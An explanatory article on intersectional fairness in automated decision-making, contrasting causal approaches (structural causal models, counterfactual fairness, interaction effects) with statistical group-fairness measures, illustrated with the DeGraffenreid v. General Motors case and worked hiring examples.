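# Causal approaches to intersectional fairness and how they differ from statistical group-fairness criteria

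## What is intersectional discrimination, and how does a causal model describe it?

Intersectional discrimination is discrimination against people because of a combination of traits, such as being both Black and a woman. An investigator who looks at one trait at a time can miss it, because an employer may treat women and Black people reasonably well overall while treating Black women badly. Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning traits on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Researchers who study automated decisions in fields such as hiring and lending look for intersectional discrimination in two ways. Statistical methods compare acceptance or error rates across groups defined by combinations of protected attributes. Causal methods estimate what would have happened to the same people had their race, gender or both been different, and trace the pathways through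 which these attributes affected the outcome.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The standard example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors (GM) and the United Automobile Workers union after losing their jobs at GM's assembly plant in St. Louis. The union contract required GM to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The women argued that this rule carried forward the effects of earlier discrimination.

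In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out facts that were largely undisputed. Until May 1970 GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. It cited state laws that limited women's working hours. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none was Black. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired six Black women as production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The cuts included everyone hired after 24 May 1968, and therefore every Black woman in production, because the plant had hired no Black women for production before 1970.

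In May 1976 Judge Harris Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the women in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). He held that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He reasoned that combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended and open a Pandora's box of new protected classes. He then considered the claims separately. He saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted it joined to another suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, Wangelin dismissed the race claim too.

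The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld the dismissal of the seniority claim because the Supreme Court had just held that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. The appeals court sent the race claim back to the lower court.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She pointed out that the women GM had hired before 1964 were white. The court had used white women's experience to decide whether there was sex discrimination, and it overlooked Black women whose experience differed. She concluded that the law protected Black women only so far as their experiences coincided with those of white women or of Black men.

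Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* a Black woman wanted to represent all the company's female employees, and the court refused because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black female. That left her with statistics on Black women alone. The numbers were so small that two promotions would have closed the gap in supervisory jobs, and the court found no case to answer. (Some courts, as Crenshaw acknowledged, did accept that the law covers Black women as such.)

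Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. A Black woman may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, or both. Sometimes she faces discrimination directed specifically at Black women, which is more than the sum of the other two. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) defines multiple discrimination as discrimination on each of several grounds taken separately, and intersectional discrimination as discrimination on their combination. This definition does not require the combined harm to exceed the sum of its parts. Other authors do require this, so readers need to check what each paper means by "intersectional".

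### A hiring tool and 400 applicants

Suppose a hiring tool judges 400 applicants, 100 from each combination of two races and two genders. It accepts the following numbers.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Both races together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

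In the table, the rates differ by 20 percentage points between men and women, 20 between white and Black applicants, and 40 between white men and Black women. The table doesn't show what produced these differences. The tool might mark Black women down, or it might reward years of experience, which Black women have fewer of because earlier employers turned them away.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework most of this literature uses, arranges such questions on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung concerns what one observes, the middle rung what follows if one acts, and the top rung what would have happened to the same individual had things been different. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, places equal acceptance rates on the bottom rung and counterfactual fairness, the best-known causal definition, on the top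 one. Answering questions above the bottom rung requires a model of how the data came about.

### The structural causal model

A structural causal model has three parts. There are observed variables, there are unobserved background factors, and there is an equation for each observed variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. For the hiring tool, let R be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. X is years of experience and S is the score. The tool accepts anyone who scores 80 or more. One model that yields exactly the rates in the table is:

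X = 2 − R − R·G + U₁

S = 20 + 10X − 10G − 10R·G + U₂

U₁ stands for everything else that affects how much experience a person has, such as age or luck. U₂ stands for everything else that affects the score, such as a well-written application. Each is a whole number from 0 to 9, and each pair of values occurs once in each group of 100.

In this model, Black men have on average one year less experience than white applicants, and Black women two years less. Each year of experience adds ten points. The tool also subtracts ten points from white women and 20 from Black women for reasons unconnected with experience. The term R·G equals 1 only for Black women, so it allows the model to include harm beyond the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking*, warn that the common practice of only adding up the influence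 of each variable cannot capture intersectional effects, and they include a product term of this kind.

An arrow diagram can show the same model, with an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. Here, race and gender each have an arrow to experience and another to the score, and experience has an arrow to the score. The diagram shows which variables enter each equation but not how they combine, so it would look the same if the effects of race and gender simply added up.

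Experience is a mediator in this diagram because the protected attributes affect it and it affects the decision. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. Race and gender are confounders of experience and score because they influence both. The employer has recorded them, so an analyst can adjust for them. Unrecorded confounders are harder to deal with. The neighbourhood where an applicant grew up could be one, if it shaped both her early jobs and the way she writes an application. Many methods assume that no such factor exists. Alvarez and Ruggieri also make this assumption, and call it "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test.

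### Observing a value and setting it

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. If X is an applicant's experience, Pearl writes do(X = 0) for setting it to zero from outside the model, which is different from selecting applicants who already have none.

In the example, the only applicants with zero years of experience are ten Black women, and their average score is 4.5. Part of the reason it is so low is that the tool subtracts 20 points from Black women's scores whatever their experience, so someone who looked only at the records would overestimate the effect of inexperience. If an intervention set all 400 applicants to zero years and left the rest of the model unchanged, the average score would be 17.

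For race and gender the two operations happen to agree, because nothing else in the model causes them. An intervention that gave every applicant the attributes of a Black woman would leave the tool accepting 80 of the 400, the same 20 percent as in the table. (Some critics doubt that setting a person's race means anything at all.)

Interventions also let an analyst separate the routes by which an attribute affects the outcome. The indirect effect passes through the mediators, and the direct effect bypasses them. Suppose the Black women in the example keep the experience they have, but the tool stops taking points from them. Their acceptance rate rises from 20 to 40 percent. If they also had the experience they would have had as white men, it would reach 60 percent. Half of the 40-percentage-point gap is therefore direct and half indirect. This split depends on which mediators the diagram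 includes. If a modeller added another, such as the wording of references, some of the direct effect might turn out to pass through it.

The layoffs at General Motors have the same structure, with hiring date as the mediator. Race and gender determined when a Black woman could be hired, and hiring date determined who lost their job. The seniority rule was not based on race or gender, so they had no direct effect on layoffs, while their indirect effect was close to total. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the Supreme Court had just interpreted the law to permit this indirect effect. Yang and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a moving company ranks applicants partly by how much weight they can lift, which gender affects. Under US law, the company might defend this practice as a business necessity. A causal model can be used to estimate how much of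 a gap is due to gender's effect on lifting ability. But whether lifting ability is a fair hiring criterion is a legal and moral question, which someone must answer before calculating how much of the gap is wrongful.

### Computing a counterfactual for one applicant

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for a particular person if some other variable had been different. For example, if the tool rejects a Black woman with four years of experience and a score of 47, we can ask whether it would have accepted her had she been a white man. Calculating the answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

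1. Infer her unobserved factors from what is known about her. For a Black woman the first equation reduces to X = U₁, so U₁ is 4. The second reduces to S = 10X + U₂, so U₂ is 7.
2. Change the attributes. Set R and G to 0 and leave both equations and both unobserved factors as they are.
3. Recompute everything that follows. Experience becomes 2 + 4 = 6 years, and the score becomes 20 + 60 + 7 = 87. The tool accepts.

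The unobserved factors can be calculated exactly here because each equation adds its factor to the other terms. In models where they can't be, the first step gives a probability distribution over their possible values, and the answer is then a probability too.

Her experience changed along with her race and gender in the counterfactual, whereas the more familiar comparison is between two people with the same qualifications. A white man with four years of experience is not her counterpart in this model. His U₁ is 2 and hers is 4, so she has more of whatever earns a person experience apart from race and gender. Alvarez and Ruggieri give a similar example in lending, where a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. They compare her with her male counterpart, who has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 under their equations.

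Changing only one attribute would not get the applicant accepted. As a white woman she would have had six years of experience and a score of 77, and as a Black man she would have had five years and the same score. The tool rejects 10 of the 100 Black women who, like her, would be accepted only if both attributes changed. It rejects another 30 who would be accepted if either attribute alone changed. It would reject 40 whatever their race and gender, and it already accepts the remaining 20.

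Those ten women are the people Crenshaw had in mind when she criticised the law's "but for" test, under which a person must show that she would have fared better but for her race, or but for her sex. They would not have fared better if only one of the two had been different. A causal model avoids this problem by changing both attributes at once. It does less to address her wider complaint that the law covers only the interference of race or sex in an otherwise neutral process, and includes no commitment to improving the conditions of people at the bottom.

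### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this kind of calculation into a definition. Write A for the protected attribute, X for a person's other recorded characteristics and Ŷ for the decision or prediction. Write Ŷ[A←a] for the value that Ŷ takes when A is set to a and everything downstream is recomputed. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

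P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. Put simply, the decision about a person must be the same as it would have been had their protected attribute been different. The formula uses probabilities because the data seldom fix the unobserved factors exactly. The terms after the bar are the evidence for the first of the three steps, and they do not hold X constant: in the world where A is different, X may be different as well. Formally A can stand for a set of attributes, but Kusner and colleagues mostly treat it as a single one with two values.

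They require fairness at the individual level because requiring only equal average acceptance rates under do(A = a) and do(A = a′) would not rule out discrimination. A tool could meet that weaker requirement while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Using any other variable will generally violate the definition. In the hiring example, this rules out experience, which both race and gender affect, so the tool would still fail if the employer deleted those two attributes from its files. Leaving race out can even create the unfairness, as another of their examples shows. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively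 than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour and ignores race therefore overcharges members of that race. If it uses colour and race together in a simple linear model, it can in effect work out how aggressive each driver is, and its prices become counterfactually fair.

Their main test used records of 21,790 students at US law schools to predict first-year grades. A model that used everything, including race and sex, had a typical error (root mean square error) of 0.873, and one that left out only race and sex had 0.894. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, so fairness reduced accuracy slightly. When the researchers changed students' race in simulated data, the predictions of both ordinary models shifted. Changing sex made little difference. The simulated data came from the researchers' own causal model, so the result depends on that model being right.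 In the more accurate of the two fair models, race and sex enter each equation as separate added terms, with no product term, so it would have missed any disadvantage specific to Black women.

Whether a policy counts as counterfactually fair depends on the causal model. Suppose the employer in the running example drops the cut-off of 80 and accepts the 50 highest scorers from each group. Acceptance rates are now equal, which satisfies demographic parity. Under the equations above, the policy is also counterfactually fair, because a person's rank within the group depends only on U₁ and U₂, which stay the same when race and gender change. Now suppose that for Black women alone the unobserved factors work in reverse, so that whatever adds years and points for everyone else subtracts them. The records would be the same as before, and so would the results of a hypothetical experiment that assigned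 race and gender at random. Yet the policy would no longer be counterfactually fair, because the employer would have made the opposite decision about every Black woman had she been a white man.

The reversed model is far-fetched, but it illustrates Silva's general point that if a rule equalises acceptance rates without regard to counterfactuals, an opponent can always find a causal model that fits the data and under which the rule is counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and they advise treating any one set as a provisional conjecture.

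## What do statistical fairness criteria check when groups overlap?

Group-fairness criteria require some statistic of the decisions, such as the acceptance rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Anyone who has the records can check this by counting, without a causal model. Counterfactual fairness does depend on a causal model, so two people who accept the same records can disagree about whether a policy is counterfactually fair, because they may hold different models.

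### Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds

Researchers first defined these criteria for one protected attribute at a time. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that a hiring tool accepts an applicant, and Y = 1 that the applicant would do the job well. A is the protected attribute, and a and a′ are any two of its values.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

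Equal opportunity considers only the applicants who would do the job well. The tool must accept the same share of them in each group, a share known as the true positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a′)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would do the job badly. The share of them that the tool accepts is the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a′), for y = 0 and y = 1

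These criteria can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would do the job well, and the tool accepts exactly those 90 people. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it accepts men at twice the rate of women and so violates demographic parity. (Papers don't use the names consistently. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, print the equal-opportunity formula under the name "Equalized Odds".)

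### Fairness gerrymandering

Now suppose a tool judges equal numbers of applicants from four groups and accepts them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Black | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checked race and then gender could find perfect demographic parity both times, even if a Black woman's chance of acceptance were less than half that of a Black man or a white woman. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party. In their more extreme example, a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. They point out that gerrymandering can happen by accident, and that it can also occur when a classifier satisfies equal opportunity. In general,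 as *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes, equalising the rates for each attribute separately does not limit the gap between combined groups.

Real data contain milder versions. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) examines a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The model wrongly predicted failure for 0.6 percent of the women who passed and 1.7 percent of the men who passed, so it seemed to favour women. But the rate was 3.9 percent for Black women and 1.5 percent for white men. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) describes a model trained to predict defendants' scores from COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to assess the risk of reoffending. The model's average error was similar across races overall but differed by race among women.

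Single-attribute checks are still common. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that seven reported results on more than one kind of attribute. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described a similar situation for language models. It created 479,066 new test items by adding attributes to existing ones, for example turning "female employee" into "older female employee". When ten models were tested on these items, the extra attributes turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, sometimes with little change in the average. The ranking of the models also depended on which attributes the items mentioned.

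### Measures for combined groups

Kearns and colleagues proposed subgroup fairness as a remedy. The auditor draws up a list of groups, which can include combined ones, and compares each group g with the whole population:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ, for every group g on the list

P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the table above, the left-hand side is 0.25 × |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.05. The other three combined groups also score 0.05, while men, women, Black applicants and white applicants each score zero. A second version compares false positive rates and weights each gap by the share of the population who belong to the group and have Y = 0.

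The weighting is used because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. The list of groups also needs limits, because if any set of people could count as a group, every imperfect tool would be unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be defined by a reasonably simple rule about protected attributes.

With many attributes, there may still be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as a well-known learning problem, predicting the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the table above, someone who knew only an applicant's race or only their gender would guess the decision correctly half the time, but knowing both would raise this to 70 percent, which shows that the tool treats combinations of race and gender unequally. No fast algorithm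 is likely to solve this problem in every case, but standard learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups, defined on 18 protected attributes in a dataset about crime.

Weighting by size can make severe unfairness to a small group look minor. Suppose Black women are only 2 percent of applicants, and the tool rejects all of them while accepting half of applicants overall. Their score is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, a fifth of what it was in the table, although the tool now treats them far worse. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that the weighting discourages data collection. If a model is right 15 percent of the time for one group and 85 percent overall, the group scores 0.007 when it makes up 1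 percent of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20 percent, so a company could look fairer by gathering less data about the people its model serves worst.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected to the weighting because minorities are the people an intersectional criterion should protect. Their alternative, differential fairness, drops it and limits the ratio between any two combined groups s and s′:

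e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | s′) ≤ e^ε, for every outcome y and every pair of groups

An ε of zero means equal rates. The largest ratio in the table is 70 to 30, for both acceptances and rejections, so ε = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Foulds and colleagues modelled the measure on the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

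Because the formula covers every outcome, a gap in rejection rates can affect ε more than a gap in admission rates. In one of the paper's examples, a university admits between 69 and 93 percent of applicants from each of four groups. The highest admission rate is less than 1.4 times the lowest, but the highest rejection rate, 31 percent, is 4.5 times the lowest, 7 percent, which makes ε 1.51.

A limit on ε for combined groups also protects each attribute alone. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it must lie between them. In the university example, ε falls from 1.51 for the combined groups to 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender. A limit on each attribute alone doesn't protect combined groups, since the gerrymandered tool has an ε of zero for both race and gender. Under subgroup fairness, a limit on combined groups doesn't carry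 over to single attributes, so the auditor has to list single-attribute groups separately. If a tool accepted 60 percent of both groups of men and 40 percent of both groups of women, each combined group would score 0.025 but women as a whole would score 0.05.

Ghosh and colleagues use a simpler measure, the worst-group ratio, which divides the lowest rate by the highest:

min P(Ŷ = 1 | s) / max P(Ŷ = 1 | s), taken over all combined groups s

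A ratio of 1 means equality, and the gerrymandered tool has a ratio of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Error rates can be compared the same way. In the bar exam model, the rate of wrongly predicted failures ranged from 0.2 percent for Asian women to 6.5 percent for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. Other papers use differences instead of ratios, as *APFEx* (2025) does for both acceptance rates and true positive rates.

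Here are the results for the gerrymandered tool and the earlier hiring tool with 400 applicants. The acceptance rates are for white men, Black men, white women, and Black women, in that order.

| Measure | Gerrymandered tool (30, 70, 70, 30) | Earlier hiring tool (60, 50, 50, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on race alone, or gender alone | 0 | 0.20 |
| Largest gap between combined groups | 0.40 | 0.40 |
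| Subgroup measure for Black women | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Differential fairness, ε | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Worst-group ratio | 0.43 | 0.33 |

A tool can get a perfect score on all of these measures by treating every group equally badly. The gerrymandered tool would pass if it accepted 30 percent of every group, even though no Black woman would be better off. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) compare a model whose true positive rates range from 50 to 60 percent across groups with one whose rates range from 65 to 95 percent. The second is better for both the worst-off and best-off groups, but differential fairness rates it as less fair. They propose a measure that also counts how well the worst-off group does in absolute terms. When they used it to test popular methods of training fairer models, none consistently beat a model trained without a fairness constraint.

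Both older definitions are still in use. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an adaptation of subgroup fairness to measure overall disparity, and differential fairness to measure the worst gap. The newest measures are meant to separate disparity from chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a group's gap that exceeds what sampling variation could explain.

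### What an auditor needs

To check demographic parity, an auditor needs the decisions and each person's group labels. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also require true outcomes, which are expensive to collect and often don't exist for people the tool rejected. An auditor can check all three criteria without explaining why the rates differ between groups.

Kearns and colleagues see it as one of the main attractions of statistical definitions that an auditor doesn't need to see, or even know about, the data a classifier uses beyond the protected attributes. A credit-scoring company could therefore undergo an audit while keeping its other consumer data secret. The figures are also hard to contest. An employer can dispute a causal model by denying that gender affects experience or by proposing a confounder that the auditor left out, but neither objection changes the finding that its tool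 accepted 20 of 100 Black women and 60 of 100 white men.

The price is that the figures are silent about causes. Foulds and colleagues accept that differential fairness does not determine whether a disparity came from discrimination or from wider social conditions. (Whether such metrics can detect harm specific to a combination of attributes is a separate problem.)

The choice of criterion also depends on causal beliefs. The tool that accepts 60 men and 30 women without error has equal error rates, which will satisfy someone who thinks the difference in ability is simply a fact about the applicants. Foulds and colleagues favour equal outcomes instead, because they think such differences often result from racism, sexism and poverty, and they assume the groups have similar potential. For cases where a difference in outcomes has a legitimate explanation, such as applicants choosing different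 university departments, they offer a version of their measure that calculates ε within each department. But acceptance rates can't show whether the choice of department is a legitimate explanation, so someone must decide that first.

### Kong's objections

The philosopher Youjin Kong rejects the idea that equal rates across combined groups amount to intersectional fairness. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), Kong argues that this approach focuses on combinations of attributes and neglects oppression. Black women are disadvantaged by racism and sexism, which intersectionality was meant to analyse, and not by the mere fact of being both Black and women.

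Kong's main example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial face-analysis software, which had error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. Kong suggests that the disparity comes from datasets made up mostly of white and male faces, the unconscious assumptions of the low-paid workers who collect the images, and companies that employ few Black women. Equalising the error rates would not change any of these conditions.

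Defenders can answer that the example also supports their side, because Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by comparing error rates across combined groups, without a theory of its origins. Foulds and colleagues even share Kong's starting point, since they derive their criterion from the premise that oppression produces group differences. Giuliani and Lombardi accept that a metric can evaluate the effects of systemic oppression without fully explaining its causes. These replies justify using the metrics to find disparities, but they don't show that a tool with equal rates is fair. Kong does agree that equalising rates is "a step forward".

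The disagreement is greater over remedies. Kong imagines a philosophy graduate programme with 30 white male applicants and three Black women. Admitting a third of each group means ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the existing imbalance, so Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two of the three women. Under differential fairness, that would be a disparity with an ε of ln 2, or about 0.69, because the criterion limits the ratio between groups' admission rates whichever group is favoured.

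Kong's other main objection is a dilemma about where to stop dividing people into groups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, and with enough attributes each person becomes a group of one. Stopping earlier means choosing which groups count. Kong gives the example of a hiring tool that prefers Asian men with work visas and degrees from the US East Coast to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. This preference could be discrimination against the second group or a coincidence. Restricting the list to groups large enough to measure would, in Kong's view, be another form of gerrymandering, because oppression is one reason why some groups are scarce in the data. Restricting it to legally protected attributes would have left out sexual orientation until recently.

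Wang and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge to choose the groups for training a model, testing whether finer divisions help, and then evaluating the model on all known groups. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a minimum standard of performance for every group and a statistical test of whether any group falls below it. A group of two or three people will rarely provide strong evidence, so the conclusion depends on whether the auditor presumes the model fair or unfair. Giuliani and Lombardi measure unfairness without listing groups. They train a neural network to combine the protected attributes into a single score that is as closely related to the decisions as possible, and use the strength of that relationship as the measure.

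All three methods still need someone to choose the attributes. Counterfactual fairness does too, because its formula doesn't specify which traits A should include, so this part of the objection also applies to causal methods.

Groups that the records leave out are harder for any method to handle. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary person, at airport security. The operator of the body scanner must select "male" or "female", and Costanza-Chock's body is likely to trigger an alarm on either setting. An auditor can't compare false-alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system has no such category. Better records would solve this, but only after someone noticed that the category was missing, and Kong regards noticing it as a political rather than statistical task.

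## How is an intersectional effect defined in causal terms?

The hiring tool in the first example accepts 60 of 100 white men and 20 of 100 Black women. Some of this 40-point gap could be a race penalty that Black men also face, and some could be a gender penalty that white women also face. The most common causal definition of the intersectional effect is what remains of the gap after subtracting both penalties. The size of this remainder depends on which people we average each penalty over and whether we compare acceptance rates as differences or ratios.

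### Non-additive and switch intersectionality

Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, wanted to help social scientists who had struggled to draw testable predictions from writing on intersectionality. They argued that some of the theory's characteristic claims are causal, so researchers can state them precisely with causal diagrams and then test them. They also replied to critics who doubt that belonging to a demographic group can cause anything. The paper offers two definitions of an intersectional effect.

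Under non-additive intersectionality, the effect of changing both attributes differs from the sum of the separate effects. If Y is the outcome, R is 1 for a Black applicant and G is 1 for a woman, the definition requires that

E[Y | do(R=1, G=1)] − E[Y | do(R=0, G=0)] ≠ (E[Y | do(R=1)] − E[Y | do(R=0)]) + (E[Y | do(G=1)] − E[Y | do(G=0)])

E stands for the average over the population, so for a yes-or-no decision each term is an acceptance rate.

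Under switch intersectionality, a cause operates only at one combination of attributes. Let X be the cause, and x and x′ two of its values. For people at the combination, changing X changes the outcome:

P(Y | do(X=x), R=1, G=1) ≠ P(Y | do(X=x′), R=1, G=1)

At every other combination of R and G, the two sides are equal.

For example, suppose a state orders its police to check the papers of any driver they suspect of being in the country illegally, and officers suspect only people who both look Latino and speak with a foreign accent. A traffic stop then raises the risk of deportation only for people with both traits.

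An ordinary causal diagram can't show that a cause has an effect only for people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a traffic stop leads to deportation only for drivers with a certain combination of appearance and accent. The diagram would have arrows to deportation from the stop, appearance and accent, but it would have the same arrows if a stop put every driver at a little risk. To show the difference, one has to write out the equation for deportation or draw a separate diagram for each combination of traits, with the arrow from the stop missing in all but one.

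A protected attribute can itself be a cause that acts only in some groups. If the hiring tool accepted 60 percent of white men, Black men and white women but 20 percent of Black women, race would affect only women's chances and gender would affect only Black applicants' chances. The tool in the running example doesn't fit this pattern, because Black men and white women are also accepted less often than white men.

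Both definitions treat race and gender as separate causes, so that one can change while the other stays the same, but some philosophers reject this assumption.

### What population averages miss

The running example should be an easy case for the first definition. Black men and white women each have a rate of 50 percent, ten points lower than white men's, while Black women's rate is 40 points lower than white men's.

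The joint effect is 20 − 60 = −40 points. The separate effect of race is the change in the acceptance rate when everyone's race is set to Black rather than white and their gender is left alone. Half the applicants are men and half are women, so the tool accepts (50 + 20)/2 = 35 percent with everyone's race set to Black and (60 + 50)/2 = 55 percent with everyone's race set to white. The effect of race is therefore −20 points, and the same arithmetic gives −20 for gender. These add up to the joint effect of −40, so by the first definition the tool shows no intersectionality.

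A little algebra shows what went wrong. Write p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ for the acceptance rates of white men, Black men, white women and Black women. The interaction contrast is

I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

which is 20 − 50 − 50 + 60 = −20 points here. Let b be the share of applicants who are Black and w the share who are women. If neither attribute affects the other and nothing confounds their effects, then

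effect of race = (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + w·I

effect of gender = (p₀₁ − p₀₀) + b·I

joint effect = (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀) + I

Each separate effect already contains part of the interaction, because the people whose race changes include women and the people whose gender changes include Black applicants. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect leaves (1 − b − w)·I, where b is the share of applicants who are Black, w is the share who are women, and I is the interaction. If the two shares sum to one, the difference is zero however large the interaction is. This happens when half the applicants are Black and half are women, or when 30 percent are Black and 70 percent are women.

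If the shares sum to more than one, the sign reverses. Suppose 80 percent of applicants are Black and 70 percent are women, and the tool treats each group exactly as before. The effect of race is now −24 points and the effect of gender is −26. The joint effect is still −40, so Black women seem to suffer ten points less than the sum of the two penalties, even though only the mix of applicants has changed.

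The remedy is to measure every effect from the same reference group. Starting from white men, changing only race lowers the outcome by ten points, changing only gender lowers it by ten, and changing both lowers it by 40. The remaining 20 points are the interaction contrast, which does not depend on the mix of applicants. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, define interaction this way for epidemiology, where the usual question is whether two exposures together do more harm than each would alone.

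Starting from Black women gives the same contrast but a different impression. Changing either attribute alone would raise their acceptance rate by 30 points, and changing both would raise it by 40, so removing just one penalty would close most of the gap.

The contrast is still an average, so opposite cases can cancel out. Of the Black women whom the tool rejects, 30 would be accepted if either attribute alone were changed, so they are rejected only because of the combination. Another ten would be accepted only if both attributes were changed, so either one is enough to keep them out. The first group lowers the contrast and the second raises it, giving −30 + 10 = −20. If there were 30 women in each group, the contrast would be zero, even though the tool would still reject 30 women purely because of the combination.

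VanderWeele and Knol distinguish statistical interaction from whether some individuals experience an outcome only when both causes are present. The contrast can still give a minimum for how many such individuals there are. If being Black or a woman never helps anyone get accepted, a contrast of −20 points means that at least 20 in every 100 people would be rejected as Black women but accepted as members of any other group.

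### Differences and ratios

Suppose another tool accepts 60 percent of white men, 30 percent of Black men, 30 percent of white women and 15 percent of Black women. Being Black halves a person's chances, being a woman halves them, and being both quarters them. The two effects combine as independent effects would when measured as ratios, but not when measured as differences. Black women lose 45 points relative to white men, whereas the separate losses for race and gender add up to 60, so the contrast is 15 − 30 − 30 + 60 = +15 points.

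An auditor who defined intersectional discrimination as harm greater than the sum of the separate effects of race and gender would clear this tool, even though Black women have by far the worst chances. An auditor who compared ratios would also clear it, but would find no interaction between race and gender.

Two attributes that both affect an outcome must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. Suppose that, starting from a rate of p, race alone changes the rate by c and gender alone changes it by d. If there is no interaction on the difference scale, the rate for both together is p + c + d. Having no interaction on the ratio scale either would require p(p + c + d) to equal (p + c)(p + d), which holds only if c or d is zero. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is "relatively uninteresting", since it shows only that both factors matter.

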